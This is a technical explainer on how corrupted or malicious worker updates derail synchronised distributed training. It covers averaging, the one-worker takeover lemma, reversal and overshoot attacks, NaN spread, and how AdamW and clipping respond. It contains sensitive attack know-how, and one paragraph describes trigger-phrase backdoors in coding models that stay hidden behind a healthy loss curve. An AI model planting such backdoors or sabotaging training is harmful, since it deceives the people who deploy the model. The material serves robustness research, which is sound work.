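# How poisoned updates make synchronised distributed training diverge, stall or collapse

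## What is synchronised training, and when is an update poisoned?

Synchronised distributed training is the standard way to train a neural network when the model or its training data is too large for one machine. Many workers, each a machine or a group of machines acting as one, train the same model. Each worker computes part of a change to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The workers combine these parts into one change, and every worker applies it before any of them continues. If one worker sends a wrong number because its chip is failing, someone fed it broken data or its owner wants the project to fail, that number goes into the change that every worker applies. The effect may fade within a few steps, or it may leave the model unable to learn or wipe out what it had learned.

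### One step of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, measured in nats, scores how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of 1/1000 has a loss of 6.9.

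The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes this list on a small random sample of the data, the batch, and then moves every parameter against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far to move. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter at 0.500 whose slope is 2 moves to 0.480, and then the next batch comes in. The formula contains no check. If a hardware error turns the slope of 2 into 2 million, the parameter lands at about minus 20,000. (Practical optimisers such as Adam, and the habit of capping very long gradients, change that arithmetic a good deal.)

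Computing the gradient takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, each layer sends its outputs, the activations, to the next layer, and the last layer produces predictions. In the backward pass, the slopes travel from the output back to the input. An error in either pass can end up in the gradient. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, describes both passes in detail.

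### Many workers, one update

In data parallelism, the plainest form of distributed training, every worker holds a full copy of the model. *The Life of a Token* works through a case with eight GPUs and a model of about 128 million parameters. The target is one update per 524,288 tokens, so each GPU processes its own 65,536 and ends up with its own gradient, about 256 megabytes of numbers. The GPUs then average their eight gradients, entry by entry, and each one applies the result to its own copy. With $R$ workers the step is

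$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

which, as *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) notes of its own training set-up, keeps the copies identical to the last bit.

There are two common ways to average the gradients. A central machine, the parameter server, can send out the current parameters, collect a gradient from each worker and combine them. Or the workers can run an all-reduce without a server, exchanging and adding up pieces of their gradients until each worker holds the same average. The result is the same for present purposes. *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) explains that the workers' models stay in sync because every worker computes the same update from the same averaged gradient.

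Averaging the gradients from equal parts of a batch gives the gradient of the whole batch, because the loss on the whole batch is the average of the losses on its parts. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this on a toy model by splitting a batch into four shards. The averaged gradient matches the whole-batch gradient to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

Averaging does not limit the effect of an extreme value. Suppose seven of eight workers send a slope of 0.01 for some parameter and the eighth sends 1,000. The average is just over 125, and all eight copies of the model update as if that were the slope. A worker with access to the values the others are sending can choose its own to make the average any number.

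Averaging at every step needs fast links between the workers. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) works with slower ones. As described in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), each worker takes many steps on its own copy of the model, 30 in the paper's default setting, and then sends the total change in its parameters, called the pseudo-gradient. The workers average their pseudo-gradients, an outer optimiser applies the average to the shared model, and everyone starts the next round from there. Federated averaging, the older method from which DiLoCo descends, reduces to ordinary data-parallel SGD if each worker takes exactly one step on a batch of the same size. DiLoCo is still synchronised, but the workers synchronise once per round, so a bad message affects a whole round's parameter change instead of a single step's gradient.

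Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead of the data. In an example from *The Life of a Token*, a network with 96 layers runs on eight GPUs that hold 12 layers each. The GPU with the first 12 layers sends its activations to the one with the next 12, and so on to the last GPU. The gradients then return along the same route. Each worker sends an intermediate value that its neighbour needs to continue, and with only one pipeline there is nothing to average it with. Large runs usually mix the approaches by running several pipelines side by side and averaging between them.

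### What counts as poisoned

A poisoned update is a contribution that differs harmfully from what an honest, fault-free worker with sound data would have sent. The definition requires harm because honest gradients also differ from one another, since each comes from a different batch, and because many real errors have little effect. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped individual bits during the matrix multiplications of a small language model. Flips in the sign or trailing digits of a number made no noticeable difference to the loss. Only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude, had a measurable effect.

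Corruption can enter at three points, one of which is the data. A worker with bad text may compute and send its gradient correctly, but that gradient is for the wrong data. Good text can cause problems too. *Multi-Dataset Inverse Problem Solving with Distributed Generative AI* (2026) points out that if one worker's share of the data over-represents some features, the average is no longer a valid estimate of the true gradient.

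Errors in the computation can also poison an update. The worst case is silent data corruption, which *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without raising any exception or error signal. Software can do similar damage. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists ways to get the combined gradient wrong, such as processing the same sample on two devices, or dividing by the size of one worker's batch instead of the whole batch.

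The last is the message. A worker or a faulty link can pass on something other than what the worker computed. In a pipeline, the message may be an activation. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls one stage and sends a false output to the next.

A poisoned update can come from a malicious participant, faulty hardware or bad data. These causes do not match the entry points one to one, because an attacker can use any of the three entry points. An attacker among the workers is unlikely inside one company's data centre, but some projects now train with machines that strangers contribute. *Agora* (2026) describes "permissionless" pretraining over the internet, though this is only similar to synchronised training, because its workers average their parameters in the background while they keep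 training.

Engineers can rarely tell the cause from the symptom alone. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity) can come from problematic data, code bugs or silent hardware errors. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, they traced three NaN incidents to infrastructure and one to user code.

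Theorists avoid this problem by ignoring the cause. They use the term "Byzantine worker", from distributed computing, for a worker that may send anything at all. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that such workers also know the aggregation rule and the other workers' gradients, and can collude. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failure, along with attacks. A defence that holds against a certain number of Byzantine workers therefore holds against the same number of broken chips. But an experiment with random bit flips is weak evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker, because an attacker can use the other workers' gradients to choose what to send and a broken chip doesn't.

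### Divergence, failure to converge, collapse

A model that gives each of $V$ tokens the same probability, $1/V$, has a loss of $\ln V$, whatever the text. That is 9.01 nats for a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 10.82 for GPT-2's 50,257. Untrained networks start very near this value. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) derives an expected starting loss of about $\ln V + s^2/2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities and is usually small. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) measured how evenly a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens spread its predictions at its first saved checkpoint, and found 98.3% of the maximum possible.

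In a clean run with GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss starts near 10.8, drops steeply, and then falls slowly towards, for example, 3. It helps to distinguish three ways that poisoned updates can spoil this curve.

In divergence, the loss or the parameters grow without bound, or become infinite or undefined. The loss curve follows the clean run's for a while, then rises through values such as 4, 7, 15 and 300 before reaching NaN. Once the loss passes 10.8, the model does worse than guessing because it puts high confidence on wrong tokens.

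When a run fails to converge, its loss may fall and then flatten too high, for example at 5 when a clean run reaches 3. Altenbernd and colleagues produced something like this with a 60-million-parameter model on a single GPU. After 1,000 steps, the clean model had a loss of 4.30, compared with 4.33 with faults at one step in a hundred, 4.77 at one step in ten, and 7.38 at every step. A loss of 7.38 matches uniform guessing among roughly 1,600 tokens. Since vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, the model had presumably learned something, but far too little. A thousand steps is a short run, so the loss may not have settled at 7.38. In another of their runs, without the usual cap on gradient length, training stalled entirely.

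In a training collapse, the loss of a model that had reached 3.5 jumps to around 10 and stays there. The numbers are finite and the machines keep running, but performance is back near the untrained level and does not recover by itself. $\ln V$ is only a rough yardstick for the collapsed loss, because a model that still gives common tokens higher probability would have a somewhat lower loss.

None of these is the same as a loss spike, which is a sudden rise in loss that may well subside. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports leaving narrow spikes alone and returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters and optimiser state) only for wide ones. A hasty diagnosis can stop a run that would otherwise finish. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) reports a run that an automatic guard stopped 96% of the way through because perplexity (the exponential of the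 loss) reached 705 in a single measurement window, when its usual level was 31.7. With a looser guard, the run trained to completion. In another run from the same paper that did diverge, cumulative perplexity climbed steadily from about 85 to 230 before the abort.

Papers also use "diverged" more loosely than this. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) applies the word to any run whose loss stays more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. This rule is sensible for counting failures, but it doesn't distinguish a run that blew up from one that collapsed and went flat.

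Some damage does not show up as a failed training curve. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on hardware that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent errors. The errors mostly changed the gradients only slightly, but they could still lead a model to different final weights and sometimes caused spikes in the training loss.

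Backdoors are a separate kind of attack, in which someone plants a hidden behaviour in the model during training. For example, a coding model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request and otherwise work normally. Lu and colleagues distinguish backdoors from attacks that hinder convergence, calling the convergence attacks "targeted" and the backdoors "untargeted", though most of the literature uses these terms the other way round. An attacker who wants to wreck a run succeeds when the loss goes wrong, while one planting a backdoor needs the loss to look healthy so that people will finish the model and use it. A good loss curve is therefore some evidence against sabotage of the run but almost none against a backdoor.

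### Why no copy stays clean

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives two conditions under which distributed training matches training on one device. The combined gradient must be the correct one for the whole batch, and all workers must hold the same parameters and optimiser state. A poisoned update in data-parallel training violates only the first condition. Every worker receives the same bad average in the same step and applies it in the same way, so all the copies end up with the same wrong parameters.

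Comparing the copies therefore does not reveal the fault. Some engineers have workers compare checksums of their parameters, which catches a copy that has drifted from the rest. But as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, this does not address a fault that arises in the forward or backward pass and then spreads through the average. They did not test the distributed case, but Wan and colleagues describe it from production: one node's corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on all workers, and the merged signal then obscures where the fault began. With DiLoCo-style rounds, the copies differ between synchronisations, so a fault stays with one worker until the round ends and synchronisation spreads it to the others.

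The last checkpoint from before the poisoned step survives, as do the workers' separate contributions if something inspects them before they are averaged. A parameter server receives each worker's gradient separately, but in a typical all-reduce the workers pass along partial sums, so no machine ever holds all the individual gradients.

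## How can one worker take over the average?

One line of algebra shows that a worker that has the other workers' gradients can set the average to any value, in every entry at once.

### One message sets the whole update

Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed weights. Suppose $n$ workers send vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$, each with one entry per parameter, and the rule combines them as

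$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i,$$

where every weight $\lambda_i$ is a non-zero number. The lemma states that for any vector $U$ whatsoever, a single Byzantine worker can make $F$ equal $U$. To prove it, let the Byzantine worker be number $n$, set $F=U$ and solve for $V_n$:

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Since $\lambda_n$ is not zero, this vector always exists, and a Byzantine worker may send any vector. For the plain average, every weight is $1/n$, so the vector is $nU-\sum_{i<n}V_i$. If seven workers send 0.01, the eighth can make the average −5 by sending 8 × (−5) − 0.07 = −40.07.

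Changing the weights doesn't stop the attacker. If a server weights each worker by how much data it holds, the attacker can scale its update to compensate. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would work, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first need a way to tell which worker is Byzantine. The lemma also covers averages of pseudo-gradients, but not rules such as the median, which are not weighted sums with fixed weights.

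Under plain SGD, whoever controls the average $U$ controls the model. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta U$, so an attacker who wants the parameters to equal some target $\theta^*$ can choose $U=(\theta-\theta^*)/\eta$ and reach it in one step, apart from rounding error. The target could be random numbers or a model the attacker trained beforehand. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) allow for both aims in *DRACO*, where an adversary may want to mislead the final model completely or to bias it towards particular regions of the parameter space.

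### What the attacker needs to know

To control the average exactly, the attacker must know the weights and the sum of the other workers' vectors for the current step before it sends its own vector. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows all of this. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) make the same assumption in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, where a Byzantine machine's vector can depend on what all the machines return.

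It is generous to assume that the attacker knows the sum of the other workers' gradients. With a parameter server, the attacker would have to intercept the other workers' messages to the server. In a ring all-reduce, a common method that uses no server, each worker cuts its gradient into $n$ slices, and the workers pass a running sum of each slice around a ring. Each slice has a different last contributor, so a worker that keeps to the schedule sees the others' complete sum for only one of the $n$ slices before adding its own part.

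An attacker loses little accuracy by not knowing the sum, though. If it sends $nU$, the average is $U$ plus $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<n}V_i$. This extra term is slightly smaller than one ordinary gradient, so when $U$ is a thousand times longer than an ordinary gradient, the error is about 0.1%.

An attacker can be more accurate by computing a gradient $\hat g$ on its own data. If all the workers draw their data from the same source, their gradients are noisy estimates of the same true gradient, so $(n-1)\hat g$ is a reasonable estimate of the sum of the other workers' gradients. If the attacker then sends $nU-(n-1)\hat g$, the average differs from $U$ only by sampling noise. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, note that an attacker needs only an estimate of the gradient to attack averaging, and that the computation fits within the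 system's normal workload. By contrast, they estimate that a precise attack on a more robust rule could take around 10²⁰ operations per step with 100 workers and a billion parameters.

### Turning the average uphill

The simplest thing to do with an estimate of the gradient is to flip its sign. Suppose the honest workers all send $g$, and a fraction $f$ of the workers send $-s\,g$, where $s$ is a positive number. The average is

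$$(1-f)\,g-f s\,g=\big[1-f(1+s)\big]\,g.$$

The bracket is positive for small $s$, zero at $s=(1-f)/f$ and negative beyond that. SGD subtracts the average, so a negative bracket moves the parameters uphill. The threshold is 99 for one attacker in 100 workers and 3 for one in four. Blanchard and colleagues describe this failure of averaging in the conference version of their paper, where the attacker has a good estimate of the gradient and sends its opposite, multiplied by a large factor.

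Real gradients differ from worker to worker, so the average is rarely an exact multiple of the true gradient. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a more general condition, based on the inner product of the true gradient and the combined vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). A small step changes the loss by about $-\eta$ times this inner product, so the loss goes up when the inner product is negative.

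The effect is easy to follow with a single parameter $x$ and the loss $x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$ and whose minimum is at zero. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and four workers. When all four are honest, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9. Now let one of them send $-7x$. The average is

$$\frac{x+x+x-7x}{4}=-x,$$

so the update is $x\leftarrow x+0.1x=1.1x$. After 100 steps $x$ is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times larger than at the start. The loss, which goes with the square of $x$, is about 190 million times larger. This is divergence, although three of the four workers sent the correct gradient at every step.

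### Overshooting in the right direction

An attacker can also cause divergence without reversing anything, by making the average too long. Give the loss a curvature $h$, so that it is $hx^2/2$ and its gradient is $hx$, and let $A$ be the factor by which the attacker scales the average. Each step is then

$$x\leftarrow(1-\eta h A)\,x.$$

The parameter grows in size whenever the factor in brackets is above 1 or below −1. The reversal attack makes $A$ negative, which puts the factor above 1. The factor is below −1 when $\eta h A>2$, and each step then carries $x$ past the minimum to a point farther away on the other side.

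With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, overshooting starts when $A$ passes 20. To cause it, one worker in four has to send more than 77 times the gradient, while a reversal only requires a multiplier slightly below −3. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten would stop an overshoot at $A=25$, since $\eta h A$ would drop from 2.5 to 0.25. It would only slow a reversal, because $1-\eta hA$ stays above 1 for every positive learning rate when $A$ is negative.

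The loss of a network with many parameters has different curvature in different directions, and updates overshoot first along the most sharply curved one. The loss is also not exactly quadratic, so the growth by a constant factor is only a local approximation.

### One NaN reaches every worker

Any sum that includes a NaN is NaN, and so is the average computed from it. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested this in a real run on two GPUs in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*. They trained a 577-parameter model with SGD and overwrote one entry of the second GPU's gradient with NaN. After the all-reduce, the first GPU had a NaN in the same entry, although its own gradient had contained none. The update then turned one parameter into NaN. The result was the same in three independent runs.

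Only one parameter went bad because an all-reduce adds vectors entry by entry. Training software packs the gradients of many parameters into shared "buckets" before sending them, but this does not mix the entries. *NEURON-Fabric* (2026) explains that the buckets are for scheduling and efficiency.

Wang and colleagues looked at a single update, but in most networks the next step would spread NaN to almost every parameter. The forward pass multiplies activations by the NaN parameter, so the outputs that depend on it become NaN, and so does the loss. The backward pass starts from that loss and produces NaN gradients for nearly every parameter, which the second update then applies on every worker. Good gradients from the honest workers can't repair this, because subtracting anything from NaN gives NaN, so the run has to restart from a clean checkpoint.

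If one worker sends infinity, the average is also infinite, because adding finite numbers to infinity leaves infinity. The update then makes the parameter infinite, and the first NaN appears only when the forward pass multiplies that parameter by zero or subtracts one infinity from another. Finite messages can also produce an infinite average. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format float16 is 65,504, so if two workers each send 40,000 and the software adds before it divides, the sum overflows to infinity.

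All of this can happen without an attacker. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit in their experiments, almost every matrix-multiplication routine in the model produced NaNs. To find the machine that produced a NaN, Wan and colleagues first run standard GPU and network tests. If those pass, they run one training step of a reference model on every machine, with predefined weights and a fixed input, and remove any machine whose output is not correct to the last bit.

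### Huge, reversed, random and zero contributions

The rows below compare different bad messages in the four-worker example. Each starts from $x=1$ with the loss $x^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Three workers are honest, and only the fourth worker's message changes from row to row.

| Fourth worker sends | Average | $x$ after 100 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (honest) | $x$ | 0.00003 | Converges |
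| 0 | $0.75x$ | 0.0004 | Converges more slowly |
| $-3x$ | 0 | 1 | Fails to converge |
| $-7x$ | $-x$ | 13,800 | Diverges |
| $97x$ | $25x$ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Diverges |
| A new random number each step (mean 0, standard deviation 100) | $0.75x$ plus noise | Typically within 7 of zero | Fails to converge |
| 100 at every step | $0.75x+25$ | −33.3 | Fails to converge |
| NaN | NaN | NaN | Diverges at the first step |

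A zero update is nearly harmless. It shrinks the average without changing its direction, which under SGD has the same effect as a lower learning rate. In Blanchard and colleagues' design, the server substitutes a zero vector when a worker's message does not arrive. An all-reduce without a server has no such fallback, so the other workers wait.

Random messages, unlike reversed ones, have no preferred direction. The honest workers keep pulling $x$ towards zero and the noise keeps pushing it away, so it never settles. In the table's example, the loss averages about 22, compared with 0.5 at the start. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) contrasts this kind of attack, which requires no knowledge of the other gradients, with an "omniscient" one that sends a large negative multiple of their sum. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a mildly Byzantine worker can speed up learning,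 because a wrong direction sometimes helps the model escape a poor local minimum.

Sending the same number every time is worse than sending random numbers of similar size, because the errors add up instead of cancelling. $x$ settles at −100/3, where the three honest gradients offset the constant. A stuck hardware value could cause this by accident.

A malicious worker can send a huge message in any direction it chooses. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, note that under averaging a single worker can drive the parameters arbitrarily far from the solution. The run diverges if the worker keeps sending huge messages or if one of them overflows. After a single finite message, the outcome depends on whether the honest workers' gradients can bring the model back.

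On the quadratic, the workers can always recover once an attack stops, because the gradient grows with the distance from the minimum. If the fourth worker reverses its gradients for 100 steps and then becomes honest, the four workers undo all the damage in 91 steps. This is why no row of the table shows a training collapse. A neural network may not recover, because a huge or reversed contribution can push it into a region where the gradients are tiny or don't point towards a better solution. Training can then collapse even though every number stays finite.

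### Does a large run dilute one worker?

If one of $n$ workers sends a message that differs from its honest one by a vector of length $D$, the average moves by $D/n$. With 10,000 workers, each has a weight of 1/10,000, so a single bad worker hardly matters as long as the size of its contribution is limited.

The quadratic shows how much protection this gives. Suppose one worker always pushes away from the minimum, but cannot send a number larger than $B$. The honest workers together send $(n-1)x$, so the two sides balance at

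$$|x|=\frac{B}{n-1},$$

and $x$ settles there. With $B=3$ and four workers, that is at 1. With 10,000 workers it is at 0.0003. Training still fails to reach the minimum, strictly speaking, but nobody would notice.

A size limit protects small runs less than these figures suggest. Xie and colleagues point out that the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, but the random variation between workers' gradients remains. Suppose this variation makes a typical honest message ten times as long as the true gradient. An attacker among four workers can then reverse the average by sending −7 times the true gradient, which is shorter than most of the honest messages. Among 10,000 workers, the attacker would need a factor above 9,999, making its message far longer than the honest ones.

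Plain averaging, however, doesn't limit the size of an update. Multiplying a gradient by 10,000 takes no more work than multiplying it by 100, and the usual 32-bit numbers go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Broken hardware can also produce values this large. Altenbernd and colleagues measured gradient norms of about 2 in most of their runs, but faults in the backward pass raised the norm to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity. They injected these faults deliberately on one GPU, so the experiment is little guide to how often this happens in real clusters. But even in an average over 10,000 workers, a gradient with a norm of 10¹⁹ would contribute a term with a norm of 10¹⁵.

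If workers' contributions have no size limit, a larger run is at greater risk, because any one worker can spoil the step. If each worker has a one-in-a-million chance per step of sending a NaN, ten workers will produce one about every 100,000 steps, and 10,000 workers about every 100 steps. Capping each worker's message before averaging would make one worker's influence on the average shrink as the run grows, at least for oversized finite values. Clipping the average afterwards reduces its size but doesn't correct its direction.

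## What does the optimiser do with a corrupted gradient?

Under plain SGD, a gradient a thousand times too large moves the parameters a thousand times too far. Most language-model runs instead limit the length of the averaged gradient and then pass it to an optimiser, usually AdamW, which rescales it separately for each parameter. Together, these stages turn most huge gradients into fairly small steps. Much of the remaining damage comes from AdamW's running averages of past gradients, because a corrupted gradient stays in them after the fault has gone.

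### The AdamW update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, described an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed how it handles weight decay, a small constant pull of each parameter towards zero, and called the result AdamW. At step $t$, with averaged gradient $g_t$, it computes

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

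$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad u_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}},$$

and then updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,u_t.$$

The first moment $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and the second moment $v_t$ is a running average of its square. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the fractions of the old averages kept at each step. With the default $\beta_1=0.9$, the new gradient gets a weight of 10%, and with $\beta_2=0.999$, the new squared gradient gets a weight of only 0.1%. The versions with hats correct for both averages starting at zero, which matters only early in training. Their ratio $u_t$ is the gradient-based part of the step before it is scaled by the learning rate. As before, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The constant $\epsilon$,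 by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. All these operations apply to each parameter separately.

The square root of $v_t$ measures how large a parameter's gradient has recently been. If the gradient is steady, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is 1 and the parameter moves by one learning rate per step. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves the step unchanged, because the constant cancels in the ratio.

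In the four-worker example, when one worker sent 97 times the gradient, the average was 25 times too large and SGD overshot. Adam would cancel the factor of 25. When a worker sent −7 times the gradient, the average pointed uphill, and Adam would climb at its normal speed. The cancellation needs the factor to stay the same from step to step, so a sudden change in size still affects the update, at least in part.

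### Clipping keeps the direction

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed gradient clipping to deal with gradients that explode in networks for sequential data. The usual version clips by global norm:

$$\tilde g=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)g,\qquad \lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

Here $g$ and $\tilde g$ are the gradients before and after clipping, and $g_j$ is the entry for parameter $j$. The norm is called "global" because the sum runs over every parameter in the model. The limit $\tau$ is often 1. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged.

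Clipping multiplies every entry by the same number, so it can't change the gradient's direction. Suppose the honest workers contribute a part of length 1 to the average, and a corrupted worker adds a part of length 1,000 at right angles to it. With $\tau=1$, clipping divides both parts by about 1,000, which leaves the corrupted part with length about 1 and the honest part with length about 0.001. Under SGD, the resulting step is no longer than a normal one, but nearly all of it goes in the corrupted direction. If the corrupted part is instead −1,000 times the honest part, the clipped gradient is the honest part with its sign flipped and its length unchanged.

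### One spike through Adam

The update equations are enough to work out what one bad gradient does to one parameter. Suppose the parameter's gradient was exactly 1 at every earlier step. Both moments are then 1, and the parameter moves by one learning rate per step, which will count as a normal step here. Ignore weight decay, $\epsilon$ and the bias correction. Then a single gradient of size $G$ arrives, after which all the gradients are 1 again. At the spike, the step is

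$$\frac{0.9+0.1\,G}{\sqrt{0.999+0.001\,G^2}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}}\approx 3.16$$

as $G$ grows. The size of the spike cancels, so a gradient a million times too large gives a step only about 3.2 times the normal one.

The first moment then carries the spike forward. Each step multiplies the spike's share of $m$ by 0.9 and the square root of $v$ by $\sqrt{0.999}$, so the spike's contribution to each step is 0.90045 times its contribution to the one before. The total is

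$$\frac{3.16}{1-0.90045}\approx 31.8$$

normal steps. About nine-tenths of this comes within the first 22 steps. A large negative spike pushes the parameter just as far the other way.

The second moment takes far longer to recover than the first, and until it does, the optimiser divides good gradients by too large a number. The table gives step sizes as multiples of a normal step.

| Size of the spike | Step at the spike | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later | Steps until back to half speed |
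|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Never falls that low |
| 100 | 3.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 5,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.16 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 19,600 |

Increasing the spike beyond about 100 hardly changes the first step, but each further factor of ten adds about 4,600 steps to the recovery. With a spike of 1,000, the parameter loses about 5,600 normal steps of movement to the slowdown, compared with a jump of 32 normal steps. This overstates the loss in a real network, where the gradient changes as the parameter moves and a parameter near its best value has little distance left to travel.

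Two published results agree with these figures. Kingma and Ba give the largest possible step as $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is also 3.16, and say it occurs when a parameter's gradient was zero at every earlier step. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated gradients that averaged 0.1, with one spike of 10. The first moment took about 50 steps to recover, and the second moment was still too high when the simulation ended at 200 steps.

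However, the step can exceed 3.16 learning rates. Twelve equally huge gradients in a row would bring it to about 6.6. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a bound on the step for any sequence of gradients. For a single parameter, the bound is $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$ learning rates, or 10 with the default settings.

The results depend heavily on $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which some language-model runs use, the largest spikes cause an immediate step of only 0.45 and move the parameter about 6 in total. After a spike of 1,000, the parameter returns to half its normal speed in about 190 steps.

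Clipping reduces the spike before it reaches Adam, but the size of the reduction depends on how many parameters are corrupted. Suppose a model has 60 million parameters, the clipping limit is 1, and the gradient normally has a norm of 1, spread evenly so that each entry is about 0.00013. If a fault makes one entry enormous, clipping scales it down to almost exactly 1, which is still about 7,700 times its normal size. That parameter takes the full step of 3.2 and then needs nearly 10,000 steps to get back to half its normal speed. Clipping also shrinks all the other entries to almost zero, so the other parameters take 90% of a normal step from momentum, and the batch contributes almost nothing to their update.

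If the corruption covers one parameter in a hundred, clipping leaves each of those entries ten times too large, as in the table's first row. If it covers all of them evenly, every entry comes out at its normal size, and even a complete reversal sets each parameter back only about two normal steps in total. So clipping protects Adam well against widespread corruption. It does little for the few parameters that a concentrated fault hits, though a large model can usually do without one parameter.

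### Flipping bits during training

Altenbernd and colleagues tested this combination of clipping and AdamW with simulated hardware errors. They trained LLaMA-type language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on English web text, using one GPU, the default decay rates and a clipping limit of 1. They used NVBit, a tool that inserts extra instructions into GPU programs as they run, to flip a bit in one input just before a matrix multiplication and restore the original value just afterwards. They paired each faulty run with a fault-free run that had the same random seed and batch order, so any difference between the two runs' parameters came from the faults.

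The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping one of the three lowest exponent bits changes a number by a factor of 2, 4 or 16, and these flips had no clear effect on the loss after 1,000 steps. Flips in the next two bits, with factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss beyond the normal variation between runs. Flips in the top three, with factors from about 4 billion to 3 × 10³⁸, produced NaN. A flip divides the number by its factor if the bit was 1, but shrinking one term in a long sum rarely has much effect.

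Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into one matrix-multiplication routine at a time in the 60-million-parameter model, which used five such routines in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. The loss rose almost only when the faults were in the backward pass.

Forward-pass errors could be just as extreme. In the routine that seems to compute attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, flips produced scores of up to 3 × 10²⁰. But the network converts these scores into weights between 0 and 1, so even a huge score can at most make one token attend entirely to another. Normalisation layers also rescale the activations between blocks. This is probably why errors in two other forward routines caused only small spikes in the training loss, which disappeared immediately. A backward-pass error goes straight into the gradient, and only clipping and the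 optimiser can limit its effect on the parameters.

The fault's physical location on the chip did not affect the final loss, which stayed around 4.6 for one backward routine and one bit, compared with 4.30 for clean runs. Every faulty run ended with different parameters from its clean twin, even when its loss was normal. In a longer stress test of 10,000 steps, repeated faults in two backward routines raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 nats for the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. Faults in this test were far more frequent than in real clusters.

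### When clipping is off, and when it backfires

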